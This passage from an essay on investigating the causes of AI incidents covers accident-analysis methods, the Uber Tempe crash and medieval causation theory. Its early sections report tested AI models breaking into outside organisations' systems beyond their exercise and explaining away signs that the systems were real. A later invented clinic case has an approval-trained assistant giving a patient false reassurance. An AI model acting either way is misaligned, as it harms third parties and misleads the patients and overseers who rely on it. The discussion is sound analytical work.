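Finding the individual changes was harder. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug difficult to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most sessions. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of the product from the public. The company had tested the length instruction for weeks without seeing a decline in performance. When it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3 per cent drop.

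InfoQ also reports an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun doing less research and reasoning before editing code. Her audit supported the complaints, but a record of decline can't by itself show which of several changes caused it.

Willison (2026) concluded that the models themselves were not to blame. That conclusion is fair for a product that declined suddenly while its underlying models still worked normally elsewhere. It is harder to defend when a system does harm that a more careful model would have avoided under the same conditions.

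### Whether a misconfiguration clears the model

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Both companies pointed to test environments run by Irregular, a firm that assesses models for security risks, where internet access was open by mistake. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

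Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", for two reasons. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had some reason to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. The models also kept to their assigned task.

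Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames "human oversight" for the choice of a fictional company name that matched a real web address. The firm saw nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, since most leading models could have broken into such a poorly protected target. But being able to break in doesn't mean a model would tend to do so. Irregular also stressed that most runs had stayed inside the simulation. If the internet was open in those runs too, the connection can't explain why only a few went wrong.

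In a letter to Meta, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and saw "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior". She asked whether Meta had rerun the model from earlier points or tried controlled variations of the test, and whether the prompts or the removal of normal safeguards had encouraged the behaviour. These are the right questions, but calling the behaviour "malicious" before they are answered assumes that the model intended harm.

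Anthropic ran many such experiments on its own models and revised its judgement in September. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task, but it now faulted them for tending to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and for continuing the task when this could do harm. It also conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

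In one experiment, researchers replayed part of the run by Claude Mythos 5 with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one point in the run, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the systems might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45 per cent. An explicit statement that the system was real stopped the original course of action in every replay, though in 22 per cent of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

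The first report described an internal research model that stopped after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when researchers replayed the run from that point in the later experiments, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck.

Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models under the same conditions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, against roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so the choice of model made a large difference, at least in the simulation. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic was also investigating itself,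 and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. This is compatible with its findings about the models, because removing either the internet access or the models' tendencies could have prevented the harm. A misconfiguration would rule out a model's own tendencies as a cause only if any other model would have done the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes the incidents to the environment and denies that a model decided to break out. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they acted as they did once there. In a separate British government test, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and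 it still took unauthorised actions there.

The instructions also contributed, since none of them listed which systems belonged to the exercise. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier. A clearer prompt would probably have helped, though a single line at the start of a run lasting many hours might not have been enough.

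### Testing P and N

In the clinic example, replays with and without the missing instruction show that P matters. The investigator still has to check why the instruction was missing from the model's input that Saturday. If it was in the clinic's prompt file but the scaffolding cut it off, rewriting the file would not fix the problem. Comparing the file with the saved text that reached the model would show whether the instruction was missing from the file or was lost later.

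The clinic could truthfully say that its assistant had been misconfigured. But the approval reward made false reassurance more likely under the same faulty prompt, so the misconfiguration does not rule out the reward as a cause.

For N, the investigator has to test the nurses' review rather than the model. One way is to slip invented conversations containing false reassurances into the nurses' normal weekday work and count how many they correct in time for a real patient to get treatment. The nurses should not know which conversations are tests, or they may read them more carefully than usual.

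Review prevents harm only if a nurse reads the conversation in time and recognises the mistake. If nurses read 95 per cent of conversations in time and recognise 95 per cent of the mistakes in them, they prevent about 90 per cent of the harms, as in the clinic's table. Weekend staff might be slower, and if they read only half the conversations in time, review would prevent about 48 per cent of the harms. N's probability of necessity would then fall from 0.90 to 0.48, well below the ATSB's threshold. The finding therefore has to specify what kind of weekend review the clinic could have provided.

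## Tracing a failure to organisational decisions

The clinic's managers never dealt with the Saturday patient, but their decision to bring the launch forward made it more likely that the assistant would wrongly reassure her and that nobody would catch the mistake. Organisational decisions usually cause harm this way, by creating conditions that make nearer causes likely. Those conditions affect everyone who works under them, so different people repeatedly making the same mistake is one clue to an organisational cause.

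### Why organisational causes go missing

An investigator who works backwards from an accident one event at a time can easily miss organisational decisions. Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge disaster shows the crew's docking procedure on one branch, and the design of the ship and the loading of the lorries on others. An investigator who asks only what the crew did, and why, may never reach those other branches.

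The organisational decisions behind the failure were part of people's normal work. A manager who saves money within the rules has made no obvious error, so an investigator looking for errors will find nothing to report.

The people who make such decisions get little warning. When a system has several defences against accidents, weakening one of them usually has no visible effect, because the others still hold. How much one person can safely cut corners therefore depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences. According to Rasmussen, constant pressure to save effort and money moves everybody's work towards the limit of what is safe, until an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident. He adds that without this trigger, another would very likely have set off the accident later. A single accident can't confirm this prediction about future accidents.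 The trigger would still pass the but-for test for the accident that did happen.

### Four methods of analysis

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with harm getting through when the holes line up. An analyst using his model lists the defences that should have stopped the harm and works out how each one failed. The analyst then identifies the active failures, which are errors and violations by people close to the event. Next, the analyst looks for local conditions that made those failures likely, such as fatigue or a heavy workload, and finally for the management decisions and practices that produced those conditions.

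Reason called these latent conditions. Underwood and Waterson explain in *Accident Analysis Models and Methods* (2013) that latent conditions can lie dormant for a long time before combining with an active failure. In a later version of the model, Reason accepted that they are sometimes enough to cause an accident by themselves, as in the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's model into a checklist with four levels. The analyst first classifies the unsafe act as an error or a violation, then identifies its preconditions, such as tiredness or badly designed equipment. The third level is unsafe supervision, such as a supervisor's failure to correct a known problem, and the fourth is organisational influences such as staffing, budgets and culture. The analyst chooses from a fixed set of categories at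 each level, which makes it possible to compare many accidents.

Rasmussen's AcciMap is a diagram with six levels, running from government policy at the top, through regulators, local government and company planning, to physical processes and people's actions, with equipment and surroundings at the bottom. The analyst first marks the critical event, the moment when the hazard got out of control, then adds what led up to it and what followed, and draws arrows from the decisions and conditions that contributed.

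One of Rasmussen's maps shows a lorry accident that spilled oil into a drinking water reservoir. Snow, a narrow road and another lorry blocking the way appear near the bottom. The company's transport schedules, the road maintenance budget and the rules for designing tanks appear higher up. Rasmussen would also ask what each decision-maker's objectives were, what they knew about the actual situation, whether they were competent to control the hazard, and whether they gave safety enough priority.

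The fourth method is Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Its underlying model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints. A constraint is a condition that must hold if the system is to be safe, for example that nobody tells a patient with urgent symptoms to wait. A controller is a person, organisation or program that is supposed to enforce it. The analyst proceeds in five steps:

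1. Identify the harm, the hazard behind it and the constraints that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who directs whom and what information comes back.
3. For each controller, find out which constraint it failed to enforce and why its action seemed right at the time. For a program, this means asking why its designers made it act that way.
4. Look for faults in the structure as a whole, such as missing information or two controllers that each relied on the other.
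5. Recommend changes to the structure.

### A chain of events or a failure of control

Underwood and Waterson group Reason's model and HFACS together because both describe latent conditions and active failures combining to produce an accident. Critics object that this still describes a one-way chain of causes, from managers to workers to harm. AcciMap and CAST belong to a different group. In these models, people act in ways that seem sensible locally, but their actions together create a danger that nothing in the system corrects. If so, removing one "root cause" would do little to prevent another accident.

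The two views are closer than they sound. Underwood and Waterson call the distinction subtle, partly because Reason came to treat managers' decisions as normal behaviour under limited resources rather than as failures. The but-for test also works well enough for a failure of control, since an investigator can ask whether the harm would still have happened if somebody had enforced the constraint.

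The control view has a clearer advantage when causes form a loop. If a machine works well, its supervisors relax and its owner employs fewer of them, so the next fault is less likely to be caught. An analyst can draw this as a long chain by repeating each step at a later date, but the chain hides how good performance weakened the supervision.

Underwood and Waterson report that in several comparisons the control-based methods gave a deeper understanding of accidents but took more time and expertise. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough for a failure confined to one component.

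### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. One operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually complete account.

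#### The last six seconds

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was travelling at 44 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Laser sensor detected her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | – |
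| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere | – |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the SUV's lane | System planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path | System recognised an emergency and held back braking |
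| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path | System sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator took the steering wheel |

The near cause was that the system failed to predict the pedestrian's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

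Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that kept the earlier positions and allowed for such crossings. The new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show which changes would have been enough.

#### The delay before braking

Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the delay, if the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, the system would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, and would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

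Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, preventing the collision already required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the second rule would have applied at once, and the alert and gradual slowdown would have come a second earlier. Removing only the second rule would have allowed hard braking for just the last fifth of a second. To get hard braking for the whole 1.2 seconds, Uber would have had to remove both rules, as it did after the crash. An investigator who applied the but-for test to each rule separately could therefore dismiss both as causes.

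The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber thought the two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, its own system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. A track test by a British research organisation supported the result. The same model of car avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

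#### The operator

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records don't support this. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

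The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. But her television programme started streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the trip. The NTSB also described an earlier glance of 26.5 seconds as deliberate. Complacency could still have built up over earlier trips and made her willing to watch television at work.

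#### Uber's supervision and safety management

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put a second person in each test car, alongside the operator, to take notes on the system's performance. It then gave the note-taking to the operator as well. Uber said that a new tablet had simplified the note-taking and that having one person per car allowed it to run more test cars.

A second operator might not have seen the pedestrian in time, since part of that job was to work on a laptop. A colleague's presence would more plausibly have kept the operator from watching television for a whole trip. The NTSB mentions both possibilities, but it had no comparison of trips with one and two operators to show how much difference going from two operators to one made.

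Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's before the crash. Rasmussen writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and the recordings were a channel for measuring whether operators followed Uber's rules. Even with infrequent checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. With so many operators breaking the same rule, it is hard to attribute the crash to one careless employee, and Uber had good reason to check more often.

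Uber's test division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also had the safety manager's duties, but no experience in safety management.

The NTSB attributed these weaknesses to an "inadequate safety culture". It had evidence of the poor culture besides the poor supervision, so this explanation is not circular. For example, Uber required drug tests but had never tested this operator, even after the crash. The missing tests did not contribute to the crash, since the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor, but they are evidence that Uber neglected its safety rules more generally.

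#### The state and federal governments

Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan before testing automated cars with an operator on board. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require or evaluate them.

It is difficult to show that stricter oversight would have prevented the crash. Four months after it, Pennsylvania published guidance saying that a company testing above 25 miles per hour would need either a second operator or specially trained single operators. Similar guidance might have made Uber keep the second operator in Tempe, where it tested at up to 45 miles per hour. But Uber could have chosen the extra training instead, and Pennsylvania officials said the crash had strongly influenced their guidance. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive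 study had measured how well such state rules work.

#### The collision on an AcciMap

The NTSB did not draw an AcciMap, but its findings fit on one.

| Level | Tempe collision | Where the arrow leads |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy | Arizona's governor allowed testing with an operator on board without an application | State transport department's lack of review |
| Regulators | The state transport department did not review test plans; NHTSA did not evaluate safety reports | Uber's freedom to choose its own safeguards |
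| Local government | The city had laid a brick path on the central reservation that looked like a walkway | Possibly the pedestrian's decision to cross there |
| Company | Uber had no safety manager, used one operator, rarely checked recordings, switched off Volvo's brakes and limited its own system's braking | Distracted operator and a car that did not brake hard |
| Physical processes and actions | The pedestrian crossed, the system mispredicted her path, the operator watched her phone | Collision |
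| Equipment and surroundings | The two radar systems used the same frequencies; it was night, and there was no crosswalk at that point | Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's brakes; the conditions of the crossing |

A cause on an AcciMap can be at a lower level than its effect. Here, the arrow from the radars runs up from the equipment to a decision by the company.

The map can also help analysts notice possible factors that an investigation did not count as contributing. An analyst who has to fill in the row for local government will probably notice the brick path, although the NTSB did not count it as a contributing factor. Signs on the central reservation told pedestrians not to cross, investigators could not find out how the woman had got there, and nobody has shown that the path influenced her. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

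### The wording of the probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and the state's insufficient oversight.

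This wording gives the operator's failure a different status from Uber's, and the but-for test doesn't justify the difference. Better supervision by Uber could also have prevented the crash, although the evidence for that is less direct. The NTSB could have concluded from the same facts that the probable cause was Uber's reliance on a single, unsupervised person to catch faults the company knew to expect, with that person's distraction as a contributing factor. That version would fit the NTSB's remark that humans are very poor at monitoring automation.

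The statement also omits the car's failure to predict the pedestrian's path or to brake, which readers have to infer from the phrase about risk assessment. It doesn't mention NHTSA either, although the report criticises the agency at length and the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, blamed its "inaction" in a separate statement.

Putting the operator first is common. In testimony about its findings, the NTSB told the US Senate that most road deaths "can be directly linked to human error". Investigators can easily reach such conclusions because, as Rasmussen observed, almost nobody follows written rules exactly.

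The NTSB says that it does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The legal consequences were much heavier for the operator than for Uber. Uber settled with members of the woman's family within two weeks of the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber's decisions could have been causes of the death even though the prosecutor saw no crime to charge it with.

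### What HFACS and CAST would each bring out

An analyst using HFACS would start with the operator's use of her phone, which was a violation. HFACS separates routine violations, which an organisation tolerates, from exceptional ones. It is not obvious which kind this was, because Uber dismissed people for using their phones but rarely checked whether they did. Complacency would be a precondition, leaving the recordings unwatched would be unsafe supervision, and the decision to use one operator would be an organisational influence.

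This shows clearly how Uber failed its operator. But the software would appear mainly as part of her working environment, even though it was driving the car. Arizona and NHTSA would be left out, because the highest of the four levels is the organisation.

With CAST, an analyst would start from a constraint, such as that the car must not hit anyone its sensors can detect. The software, the operator, Uber's engineers and managers, and both governments were supposed to help enforce it. The engineers' delay seemed reasonable because false alarms were dangerous and the operator would step in. The managers' decision to use one operator seemed reasonable because the tablet had made the job easier, but that decision made her less likely to be paying attention when the engineers were relying on her to make up for the software's limits.

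A CAST analysis would also draw attention to information the operator lacked. The system gave her no signal when it began to hold back braking, and it sounded the alert a second after detecting the emergency, even though the design relied on her to respond. Analysts using HFACS can classify this fault as a precondition, but CAST requires them to look for it by examining what each controller could know.

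CAST is the better choice for Tempe, and for other AI systems that act for themselves, because it treats the software as one of the controllers. Its weakness is that an analyst must find out why each action seemed right, and the people involved may not remember or may have reasons to hide it. The NTSB's report gives Uber's official reasons for using one operator, whereas Landsberg wrote that Uber had dropped the second person because "everything was going so well". If Landsberg was right, the managers had become complacent in the same way as the operator, but an analyst would need the records of that decision to know.

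Researchers have begun to consider such methods for AI systems. Ezell and colleagues, for instance, discuss HFACS in their framework for AI agents. An analyst using either HFACS or CAST to study a case such as OpenAI's GPT-4o update would have to examine the decision to launch it as well as the training behind it.

### Testing O

To show that the early launch caused P and N, an investigator in the clinic example needs to know what would have happened if the launch had kept its original date. Draft instructions from before the launch was moved might already contain the line about urgent symptoms, with a note to test it later. An old staff roster might show nurses on weekend duty from the original date. Without such records, blaming P and N on the managers' rush is no better than a guess.

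The answer affects how much the early launch mattered. If the old roster had no weekend nurses either, the early launch caused only P. Keeping to the original date would then have left 40 harms per 1,000 urgent conversations rather than 4, and O's probability of necessity would fall from 0.99 to 0.87.

The investigator should also ask why the early launch seemed right to the managers. Perhaps the assistant had done well in a weekday trial, when nurses corrected its mistakes before anybody came to harm. If the managers saw only the number of patients harmed, not how often nurses stepped in, the trial would have made the assistant look safer than it was. The clinic could then make the same mistake at its next launch, even if it kept to the planned date, unless the managers were also told about the nurses' corrections.

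## How one cause depends on another: medieval accounts

The clinic's managers harmed the patient only through the missing instruction and the missing nurse, and the approval reward harmed her only through the assistant's reply. When one cause works through another, it isn't obvious how much the nearer cause does by itself. Medieval theologians and philosophers developed a careful vocabulary for this question when writing about God and the created world, and their arguments make sense only in those terms.

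### What is left for near causes to do

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued in *Summa Contra Gentiles* that God created the world and also keeps it in existence from moment to moment. He compared existence to the brightness of air, which lasts only while something shines on it. In his view, no created thing has existence as part of its own nature, so everything created would vanish if God stopped sustaining it. He held the same view of powers, such as fire's power to heat, which he thought God causes continually rather than giving once and for all.

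If God is at work whenever a fire heats a pot, the role of ordinary causes like the fire is puzzling. Medieval writers called God the first or primary cause, and called fires, animals and people second or secondary causes because they act under the first.

Aquinas lists three objections to the idea that God and the fire both heat the pot. A single action cannot come from two agents. If either agent's power is enough, the other agent is superfluous. And if God produces the whole effect, the fire has nothing left to produce. (Modern philosophers raise a similar problem about minds and brains, called the exclusion argument.)

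### The first proposition of the *Liber de causis*

The *Liber de causis*, or *Book of Causes*, gave medieval readers a strong statement of the first cause's importance. It is a short Arabic treatise, probably from ninth-century Baghdad, based largely on the work of the Athenian philosopher Proclus (Taylor 2012, *Primary Causality and Ibda‘ (creare) in the Liber de Causis*). A twelfth-century Latin translation survives in more than 250 manuscripts. Its readers thought Aristotle had written it until Aquinas showed that it depended on Proclus.

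The first proposition of the *Liber de causis* is that a primary cause has more influence on an effect than the secondary cause that immediately precedes it. If A causes B and B causes C, then B depends on A for both its existence and its power to produce anything, so B's effect on C also depends on A. The *Liber* infers that A acts on C before B does, and that A's influence remains when B's stops.

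The *Liber* gives the example of a man, who must be alive to be human and must exist to be alive. Life is therefore a near cause of the man, and existence is a remote one. If he loses his reason, a living animal remains, and if that animal dies, something still exists. It concludes that existence is more a cause of the man than life is.

Taylor points out that Proclus meant causes that must all be active together, unlike a series of parents and children. If one dropped out, everything below it would fail. It is less clear whether A could produce C without B, the intermediate cause. On Taylor's reading, Proclus gives A enough power to do so, but in the *Liber* the first cause produces lower things only through intermediate ones. Fidora and Pardo Pastor (2001), in *Liber de causis*, trace a further difficulty in the Latin text to the translator, in whose version the near cause "follows" its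 effect, whereas in the Arabic the cause is next to its effect.

A remote cause of this kind does "more" in the sense that it is needed for more things and often lasts longer. The argument supports this sense better than the sense of explaining what a particular thing is. Existence is needed for a stone as much as for a man, so it can't explain why this thing is a man rather than a stone. The near cause matters more for that question.

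### The whole effect from both causes

Aquinas answered the three objections by denying that the two agents divide the work between them. The lower agent's power to act depends on the higher agent, which may give, preserve or apply that power. A workman, for example, applies a saw's power to cut, often without having made the saw. When he saws a board in half, he and the saw each cut the whole board. In the same way, Aquinas held, God and the fire each produce all of the heat, but in different ways.

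Some joint efforts can be divided into each contributor's share. *Causalidad eficiente en el conocimiento intelectual actual según Juan Duns Escoto* (Mayocchi, 2017) discusses the philosopher John Duns Scotus's example of two people pulling the same load. Both do the same kind of work, so we can ask how much of the force each supplied. But it makes no sense to ask what percentage of a cut came from the workman rather than the saw.

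Aquinas rejected the objection that if God and a fire both heat a pot, one of them is superfluous. He replied that the fire heats only by God's power, so its action can't replace God's. He added that God could heat the pot without a fire, but chose out of goodness to let created things be causes too.

The doctrine depends heavily on what "in different ways" means. In the case of the workman and the saw, the difference is that he guides the blade and its teeth cut the wood. For God and the fire, Aquinas answers that existence is the proper effect of the first cause, while secondary causes determine what sort of thing exists. God's action explains why there is anything in the pot at all, and the fire's explains why there is heat there and not cold. This comes close to dividing the effect after all, with its existence from God and its character from the fire. Aquinas could reply that nobody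 can separate the existence of the heat from its being heat. That seems fair, but then the doctrine rests on his theory of existence as well as on the example of the tool.

### Rival answers

The simplest way to remove the puzzle is to deny that near causes do anything. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, argued that when cotton touches a flame and burns, we see only that the contact and the burning occur together, not that the contact causes the burning. He held that God creates the burning each time, usually in the same order, but is free to do otherwise, which leaves room for miracles. Historians call this view occasionalism, because the flame is only the occasion for God's act.

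Aquinas attacked a view of this kind, which he attributed to certain Muslim theologians. They had argued that heat is a property of one body and can't travel to another, so God must create the heat in the second body. Aquinas replied that fire causes new heat in a body capable of becoming hot, rather than passing on its own. He also argued that if God alone acted, and acted in the same way everywhere, fire and ice would have the same effects.

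That second argument is weak, because an occasionalist can say that God chooses to create heat near fires and cold near ice. His argument from science is better. We learn what a thing is like from what it does, so if created things did nothing, we couldn't learn about them by studying their effects. Al-Ghazali's followers could still predict that cotton will burn, since God usually keeps to the same order, but they couldn't learn anything about the fire from the burning.

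Durandus of Saint-Pourçain, a Dominican who died in 1334, went to the opposite extreme. He held that God gives fire its nature and powers and preserves them, but that the burning is the fire's own action and God has no direct part in it. He pressed a difficulty that Aquinas had tried to answer. If God and the fire perform the same action, it is hard to see how each can do so directly, and if they perform two actions, one of them is unnecessary.

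The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez replied to Durandus in 1597. Durandus had accepted that an effect needs God to go on existing. Suárez argued that it must then need God just as directly to begin existing, since a thing is no less dependent when it is new. His other argument came from the Book of Daniel, in which three young men walk unharmed in a furnace. According to Suárez, God only had to withhold cooperation from the fire. If Durandus were right, God would have had to block the fire or take away its power.

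The furnace argument will persuade only people who already think it unfitting for God to obstruct a fire. The argument about beginnings is stronger, but a defender of Durandus might answer that it is enough for God to preserve the cotton and the fire, because the burning is only a change in things he already preserves.

No experiment could settle this dispute. All of these writers would agree that the cotton would not have burned if nobody had brought it near the flame, so the but-for test gives the same result on every view. They disagreed about why that is true.

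### Whether defects belong to the lower cause

If God acts in everything, God also seems responsible for whatever goes wrong. Aquinas addressed this problem in *The Cause of Evil*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*, using the example of a limp. The power of moving causes the walking, but the bent leg makes it crooked. Likewise, whatever is real and active in a bad action comes from God, and the defect comes from the created cause.

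It would be easy to turn this into a general rule that defects belong to the lower cause, but Aquinas's text doesn't support such a rule. The example concerns a defective second cause under a first cause that has no defect. Where the higher cause can itself be defective, he allows several other explanations:

- The main agent may be weak. Young children walk badly because their power of movement is weak, whatever the state of their legs.
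- The material may be unsuitable. A fire can fail to heat something that does not take heat well.
- The harm may be a by-product of success. The better a fire burns, the more thoroughly it destroys the water near it, although the fire doesn't aim at that.
- The agent may fail to act. People blame a sailor for the loss of a ship when he didn't do what was needed to save it.

Suppose the higher cause chose the defective instrument, as when a carpenter has a sharp saw and a blunt one and picks up the blunt one. The ragged edge of the cut comes from the saw's teeth, as the limp comes from the leg. But the carpenter's choice is also a cause, because the sharp saw would have left a clean edge. This is true even if he did not know that the saw was blunt. Whether the choice was also a fault depends on what he knew or should have checked.

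Aquinas faced this objection too, since on his view God made the things that fail. He accepted that God is incidentally a cause of decay, because God chose a well-ordered universe, and such a universe includes things that can decay and sometimes do. He denied that God is a cause of sin, which he attributed to a failure of the created will. He also said that the comparison with the sailor doesn't apply to God, because God never fails to do what is needed, a defence that a carpenter can't make.

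### Scotus's two ways of ordering causes

Duns Scotus (about 1265 to 1308) had a different reason for studying how causes depend on one another. He wanted to prove that there is a first cause. Some philosophers believed that generations of living things could go back for ever without one. Scotus replied in his *Ordinatio*, the revised text of his theology lectures, that they had allowed an endless series only for one kind of order among causes. Counet (2019) observes in *Duns Scot et le Liber de causis* that Scotus seldom refers to the *Liber*, but Scotus's distinction between kinds of order helps to show which causes the book's first proposition could be true of.

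In an essentially ordered series, a later cause depends on the earlier one in the act of causing, whereas in an accidentally ordered series it may owe its existence to the earlier one but can act without it. Mayocchi illustrates the first kind with a hand moving a stick that moves a ball, an example from another part of the *Ordinatio*, and the second with a grandfather, father and son. Later writers often replace the ball with a stone.

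| Mark | Hand, stick and ball | Grandfather, father and son |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence in the act of causing | The stick pushes the ball only because the hand pushes the stick | The father owes his existence to the grandfather but fathers a child by his own power |
| Difference of order | The hand contributes in a different and higher way than the stick | Both men contribute in the same way |
| Need to act together | The hand must push while the stick pushes | The father can have a son after the grandfather has died |

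Scotus thought that the difference in order followed from the dependence. He argued that a cause never essentially needs another of its own kind to act, because one cause of that kind is enough. A blog post, *Speaking of Essentially Ordered Causes* (2008), illustrates what he meant by a higher cause. Leonardo could have painted the *Mona Lisa* with a different brush, but that brush could not have produced it in somebody else's hand.

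#### Why only one kind needs a first member

If a stick pushes only because something pushes it, adding more sticks behind it doesn't explain the push. Scotus generalised this to all causes that need another cause in order to act. He argued that the whole collection of them must depend on something outside it, because if it depended on one of its members, that member would be a cause of itself. The outside cause must therefore act without needing another. He added that an endless series of this kind would require infinitely many causes to be acting at once, which no philosopher had accepted.

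Neither argument applies to fathers and sons. Each father acts by his own power, and the earlier ones need not still be alive, so the family could in principle have no first member. Scotus did think that an endless succession would need something permanent outside it to keep it going, but this would be essentially prior to the whole family, not its earliest member.

A critic can dispute the step from each cause to the whole collection. If every cause in an endless series depends on the one before it, the critic can say that each is accounted for and that the collection needs no cause of its own. Scotus has to answer that a borrowed power to act must come from something that did not borrow it. That is plausible for sticks, but a critic who accepts endless borrowing won't find a contradiction in it.

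#### Objections to the marks

The ball starts moving slightly after the hand, because a push travels through a wooden stick at roughly the speed of sound in wood, taking a fraction of a millisecond to cover a metre. If the hand vanished once the push was on its way, the ball would still move. On a strict reading, then, Scotus's own example would fail his test of acting together. A better test is whether the later cause would soon stop having its effect if the earlier cause stopped.

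The marks also don't always occur together. Two people pulling a load too heavy for one must act together, as the hand and stick do, but they do the same kind of work, as the father and grandfather do. This is a counterexample to Scotus's claim that one cause of a given kind is enough.

Scotus recognised more than one sort of essential order. According to Mayocchi, the higher cause sometimes gives the lower one its power, and sometimes only sets in motion a power that the lower one has from elsewhere, as the hand does with the stick. In other cases, each cause acts by its own power without moving the other, and the effect needs both. Scotus's main example was understanding something, which takes both a mind and an object. He ranked one of these two causes as more perfect, but thought that together they could produce a better effect than the more perfect one could alone.

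### Sorting the causes of an AI incident

None of the writers discussed here applied Scotus's marks to AI systems. The application below is new, and its main test is whether the causes must act together.

For each factor in the clinic example, an investigator can ask how much harm there would have been if the factor had never existed. The investigator can also ask how much there would have been if the factor had existed as before but ended that Saturday morning, just before the patient wrote. An ordinary but-for test addresses only the first question. The figures below, like the rest of the example, are invented.

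| Factor | Harms per 1,000 urgent conversations if it had never existed | Harms per 1,000 if it had ended that morning |
|---|---|---|
| T (approval reward) | 120 | 300 |
| P (missing instruction) | 40 | 40 |
| N (no nurse review) | 30 | 30 |
| O (early launch) | 4 | 300 |

For P, "ended" means somebody added the missing line. For N, it means a nurse as good as the weekday ones came on duty. For O, it means the managers gave up their hurried schedule after the launch. If they took the assistant offline instead, that would be a new decision with its own effect.

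The approval reward resembles the grandfather. The developer used it to adjust the model's weights, and the weights then produced replies without it. Deleting the reward on that Saturday would not have changed the replies. Similarly, goblins kept appearing in the output of OpenAI's models after the reward that had favoured them ended.

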